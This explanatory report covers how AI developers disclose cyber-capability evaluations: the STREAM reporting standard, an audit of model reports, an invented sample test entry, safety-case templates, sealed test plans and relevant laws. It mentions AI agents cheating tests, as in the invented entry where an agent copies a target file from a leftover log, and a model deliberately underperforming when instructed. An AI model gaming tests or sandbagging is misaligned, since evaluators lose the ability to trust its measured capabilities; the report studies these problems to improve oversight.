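Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark to check whether a published score is typical, but few do. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A single published score is therefore often a poor guide to what another tester would find. Different settings could produce these differences, so they don't show that anyone hid unfavourable runs.

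Outsiders can't make this check on a private test because they can't rerun the tasks, and without numbered transcripts they can't see that some runs are missing. If the evaluator also omits the settings, even a second tester with access to the tasks couldn't tell whether a different score came from selective reporting of runs or from a different budget.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by accounting for every run, which doesn't require revealing any tasks. Heldt and colleagues reported what happened to all 50 runs they planned for one experiment: 45 produced usable results, two had errors in the test software, and three never received a score. In a larger set, they discarded 34 of 288 records and said they did so without regard to the scores. Discarding runs as "faulty" only when the model failed would raise the average. Readers still have to trust the team's count, since an evaluator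 could hide a run by leaving it out of the total too.

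## What a transparent report would contain

Developers have no agreed list of what to disclose about a cyber test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports (STREAM) for tests of chemical and biological skills. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for judging how well a model report describes such tests, and most of them would work for hacking tests too.

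### The STREAM standard

The three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also tested a near-final version on two real model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

| Group | Criteria | What readers should learn |
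|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which attacker and ability the test concerns, which scores would be worrying or reassuring, and what a typical task looks like |
| Construction and grading | 9 | How many tasks there are, who wrote the answers, and how people or models graded the responses |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which model version the testers used, which safeguards were on, and what prompts, tools and budget the model had |
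| Performance | 3 | The main result, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people do, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and who disagreed |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

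A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for meeting only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For example, it earns half a point on uncertainty for giving a confidence interval or similar measure, and a full point if it also gives the number of runs. Details that appear only in another document don't count, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one place. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion that applies.

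The score measures only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a badly designed test as long as readers could see from the report that the design was bad.

### The first audit

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, all three researchers settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

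Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and 8 of those fully. No single test met nearly as many. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for another biology test. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Each company could therefore have improved its report considerably by copying what its competitors already did.

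None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The researchers found no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking one correct answer. The test's makers later ran both models in a harder format that required picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1. But OpenAI could hardly have warned readers about this, because the makers recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out.

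In another example, Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts answered in a harder format than the model did, so that comparison favors the model. The researchers disclose this in a caption, so readers can discount the comparison.

Three reports are a small sample, and the researchers chose companies that were already among the most open, so the average report at the time probably disclosed less. The researchers think reports have improved since then, and OpenAI's treatment of contamination in the Astra card is an example.

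### What cyber tests need besides

McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward, but no cyber version appears to exist. The criteria on threats, performance, baselines and interpretation would carry over almost unchanged. The grading criteria matter less when a program grades answers by comparing two strings, but they still apply when an AI judge decides whether an exploit used the intended flaw.

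Most cyber tests now involve agents, but STREAM is designed mainly for question-and-answer tests. It has some rules for agents, such as describing the scaffold and the conditions for success. The best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agentic tests because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffolds and isolation. It refers readers to other documents, including a draft by the US standards agency NIST. In its request for comments on that draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST conceded that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

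Reuel and colleagues found that every agentic benchmark result in their database was missing both the evaluation plan and the limits on each run.

A cyber version of STREAM would need to add at least these items:

- **Scaffold.** The report should give its name and version, the tools it provides, and any hints about the target.
- **Limits.** It should list every cap on tokens, turns and time, and how many runs each cap stopped, since scores on long attacks depend so heavily on the budget.
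- **Network access.** Readers need to know what the agent could reach outside the test, and whether the tester checked.
- **Safeguards.** Refusal training and separate classifiers need separate entries, along with the number of runs in which the model refused.
- **Cheating checks.** The report should say who reviewed the runs, what they counted as cheating, and how many successes they struck out.
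- **Attack stages.** It should say where the agent started, which stages it had to complete, which stages the test left out, and whether anything reacted to the attack.

Evaluators could take the stages from the MITRE catalogue or a shorter list. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring scheme with six attack capabilities, including vulnerability research and exploit development, which the company drew from documented real-world operations. Six headings are coarse, but a developer could mark each one as tested, partly tested or untested in a single line.

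### A sample entry

The entry below describes an imaginary test of an imaginary model. Every figure in it is invented.

| Item | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Threat | A criminal with basic training uses the model to steal data from a small company |
| Task | One simulated office network of 8 machines; the agent starts with network access but no login and must retrieve a hidden file |
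| Stages | Scouting, entry, password theft, moving between machines, data theft; no phishing, and nobody responds to alarms |
| Model version | A release candidate; the released model had one more week of training |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off, refusal training on |
| Scaffold | A public scaffold, version 2.1, with a command line and a browser; no hints |
| Network access | None, apart from a local copy of common software packages |
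| Limits per run | 50 million tokens and 8 hours |
| Runs | 22 planned; a server fault stopped 2 before the agent's first command; 20 counted |
| Result | 8 successes in 20 (40%; 95% interval 22% to 61%) |
| Failures | 4 refusals, 1 disallowed shortcut, 6 out of tokens, 1 gave up |
| Smaller budget | 3 successes in 20 further runs with 10 million tokens |
| Cheating check | Two people read all 20 main runs; in one, the agent copied the file's contents from a leftover log, which counts as a failure |
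| Human baseline | 6 professional testers had 8 hours each on the same network; 5 succeeded |
| Cost | $70 per run on average |
| Decision rule, fixed before testing | 5 or more successes trigger stronger safeguards; 2 to 4 require more tests; 0 or 1 count as evidence of inability |
| Review | 9 days between the last run and the release decision; one of five reviewers wanted a larger budget tested first |

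If the developer had published only "40% on our office-network test", readers wouldn't know whether the model had solved 40% of the tasks or succeeded in 40% of its attempts, or whether a professional would score 20% or 100%.

The full entry shows that the 40% success rate probably understates what the model can do. The model refused four times and succeeded in half of the other 16 runs. In six of the failed runs, the agent ran out of tokens, so a larger budget might have turned some of them into successes. The model succeeded eight times at the larger of the two budgets tested and three times at the smaller. This also suggests that more tokens help, although with only 20 runs at each budget, the difference could be due to chance.

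Readers can also calculate that twenty runs at $70 each cost $1,400, or $175 per success. They can see that the human comparison is weak, because five successes among six people are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, a range that overlaps with the model's interval. They can also see that the test provides no evidence about phishing or about networks with alert defenders.

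The entry even lets readers dispute the developer's rule, which treats one success in 20 as evidence of inability. A model with that result could have a true success rate of up to 24%, which would be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. This weakness in the rule doesn't affect the developer's conclusion about this model, but it might affect the conclusion about the next one.

### From results to a safety case

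The invented rule doesn't include a reason why five successes should matter. A developer can give that reason in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use safety cases.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a template for cyberattacks. It supports an inability argument, meaning that the model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. The argument runs from a broad claim down to test results:

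1. The developer claims that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It divides the risk into conventional attacks, which experts can list in advance, and new kinds of attack, which it must watch for after release.
3. For conventional attacks, it describes specific dangers, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
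4. It chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack. The template uses two sets of CTFs, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, and requires evidence that success on them predicts real skill.
5. It sets a pass mark based on how people perform. The model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above.
6. It reports the results, with evidence that the testers got the best out of the model and that the model did not deliberately underperform.

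The template also lists "defeaters", or reasons a claim might fail. For example, a developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks its model does badly, and a hostile state might have better training data than the evaluators. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders review the choice of tasks and setting cautious thresholds to allow for better-equipped attackers.

This structure lets critics see exactly where to object. One weak point is the advice to test the easiest dangers first, which assumes that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. Tasks that are harder for people aren't always harder for AI, as the results on Irregular's FrontierCyber showed.

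A long argument can also be weaker than it looks, because being fairly sure of each step doesn't justify being fairly sure of the conclusion. The template treats each claim as simply true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. If a conclusion depended on five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. Real claims are rarely independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

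The template is least useful for the strongest models. Eight successes in the invented test would be enough to disprove a claim that the model can't carry out that kind of attack, and the developer would have to base its case on safeguards instead, as OpenAI does with Astra. The template also stated in 2024 that leading models were very unlikely to be able to underperform on purpose, but Astra has since done so when instructed to.

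### Showing sensitive material to some readers

Some evidence in a safety case may be unsafe to publish, for example because it describes an unpatched flaw. Under STREAM, a developer can leave such details out without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement about them in the report.

Redaction can also leave a lot visible. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the evaluators black out the name of a pathogen and the steps of a protocol, but still show the form of the question, the approximate length of the answer and the task's difficulty compared with the others. A cyber report could similarly give the type of software, the type of flaw and the number of steps in the attack without naming the product.

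Developers can combine several kinds of partial disclosure, each of which leaves something to trust:

| Method | What a reader can verify | What the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Whether the conclusion follows from the published figures | That the figures are correct and complete |
| Full report for vetted readers, with their public statement | That someone outside the company has seen the evidence, and what they thought of it | The vetted readers' skill and independence, and that the company showed them everything |
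| Published hash of a sealed test plan | That the developer did not change the plan after publishing the hash | That it followed the plan, and had not already run the test |
| Independent rerun | Whether another tester gets a similar result | That the tester had the same model and reported every run |

Before running a test, a developer could write down its tasks, number of runs and decision rule in a file and publish the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents. Changing a single character in the file would produce a completely different hash, and nobody could feasibly recover the file from the hash. Later the developer could release the plan, or show it to a vetted reader, who would recompute the hash and check that it matched.

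The developer should add a long random string to the plan before computing the hash. Otherwise, a reader who knew everything in the plan except the pass mark could try every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one produced the published hash.

A dishonest developer could still publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the one that suited the results. An outside registry that accepted one numbered plan per test would make this harder. Sealed plans therefore work best at preventing developers from moving the threshold after seeing the score. Even public plans are very rare now. None of the 635 benchmarks in Reuel and colleagues' collection had a recorded link to a plan registered in advance.

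Independent reruns provide the strongest check on a score, but they need enough attempts. On the invented test, five successes in 20 by a second tester would be consistent with the developer's eight. A tester with new private tasks could also check whether contamination had raised the score. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, though it begins with models that interpret images rather than with hacking.

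Readers who find a discrepancy also need a way to get an answer. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard card for a model's test results, with a form for challenging its claims, a named team to respond, and published deadlines. Each card has a space for risk assessments by outsiders. In the sample cards for two openly available models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, that space is marked "N.A.", which at least makes the absence obvious.

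### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out evaluations and adversarial testing. Providers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The code requires signatories to assess risks including cyber offence.

Under the code, a signatory prepares a model report before release and gives it to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The report must explain how the testers elicited and scored the model's performance, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories need only publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Since August 2026, the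 Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires more public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They must send summaries of the risks from using models inside the company to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

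Developers in California may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule is useful because readers learn that something is missing.

The California law doesn't list test settings such as the number of attempts or the token budget, so a company could apparently comply with a summary that left them out. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that only helps a human hacker might fall outside that definition.

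The main duties in New York's RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks, which they may redact to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other things. They will also have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

A company that operates in several places may prefer to write one report for all of them. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy research institute IAPS, offers a common standard for reports on internal use that is meant to satisfy three sets of rules, including the EU code. METR (2025) has released an example safety framework that anyone may copy, with sections on evaluation staff, resources and rigour.

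### Cost, box-ticking and false precision

Some developers may object that fuller reports would take too much time, especially just before a release. McCaslin and colleagues reply that evaluators would mostly be writing down what they have already done, and that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria. They also provide a three-page template.

This is a good answer for settings, since a tester who sets a token limit already knows it. It is less convincing for human baselines, which someone has to collect. At $200 an hour, the rate in one of STREAM's invented examples, six professionals working eight hours each would cost $9,600, and a longer cyber range could cost several times as much. STREAM therefore lets a developer explain why it has no human baseline and offer another comparison.

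Past experience supports the objection more than it supports the replies. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted earlier forms and checklists, which take a lot of effort and often repeat work already done for a model report. Their evaluation cards are meant to avoid this extra work by collecting information automatically from existing databases. Each card flags missing settings, shows who reported a result, and warns when scores from different sources differ. One version is for researchers, and another is in plain language for policymakers.

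Automatic collection saves work but can't recover what nobody recorded. Across the benchmarks in the collection, the typical card was only 10.7% complete.

Box-ticking is a more serious worry, because a developer could fill in every field and still tell readers very little. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask about the expertise of the people who wrote the test questions, rather than whether the report describes how the developer made the test.

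Asking specific questions doesn't solve the weighting problem. A developer earns the same point for stating the number of tasks as for stating what evidence would have changed its conclusion, although the second is far more informative and much harder to fake. A company that wanted a better total could collect the easy points first. Reuel and colleagues avoid creating that incentive by giving no grades. Publishing the result for each criterion, as Reed and colleagues did, also makes important gaps easier to see, even when the total is good.

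The last objection is that numerical thresholds create false precision. Goemans and colleagues put the threshold at the top of their safety case in words, because linking test scores to a numerical level of risk would suggest a rigour nobody can yet achieve. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed developers' cyber thresholds and found many only weakly connected to evidence. They argue instead that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. To handle the uncertainty, they propose Bayesian networks, which combine estimated probabilities for the separate steps of an attack and update them as evidence arrives.

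A numerical threshold can still be hard to use. The AI company Magic set one at the point where its model makes finding new zero-days at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. To apply it, Magic would need to know how much attackers now spend to find them, which is very hard to establish.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their dispute is mostly about putting numbers on risk in the outside world. A rule such as "five successes in 20 runs" covers only test results, so a developer can state it exactly while admitting that the link to real harm is a matter of judgement. The rule also doesn't have to be binding. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, and revise it openly as they learn more.
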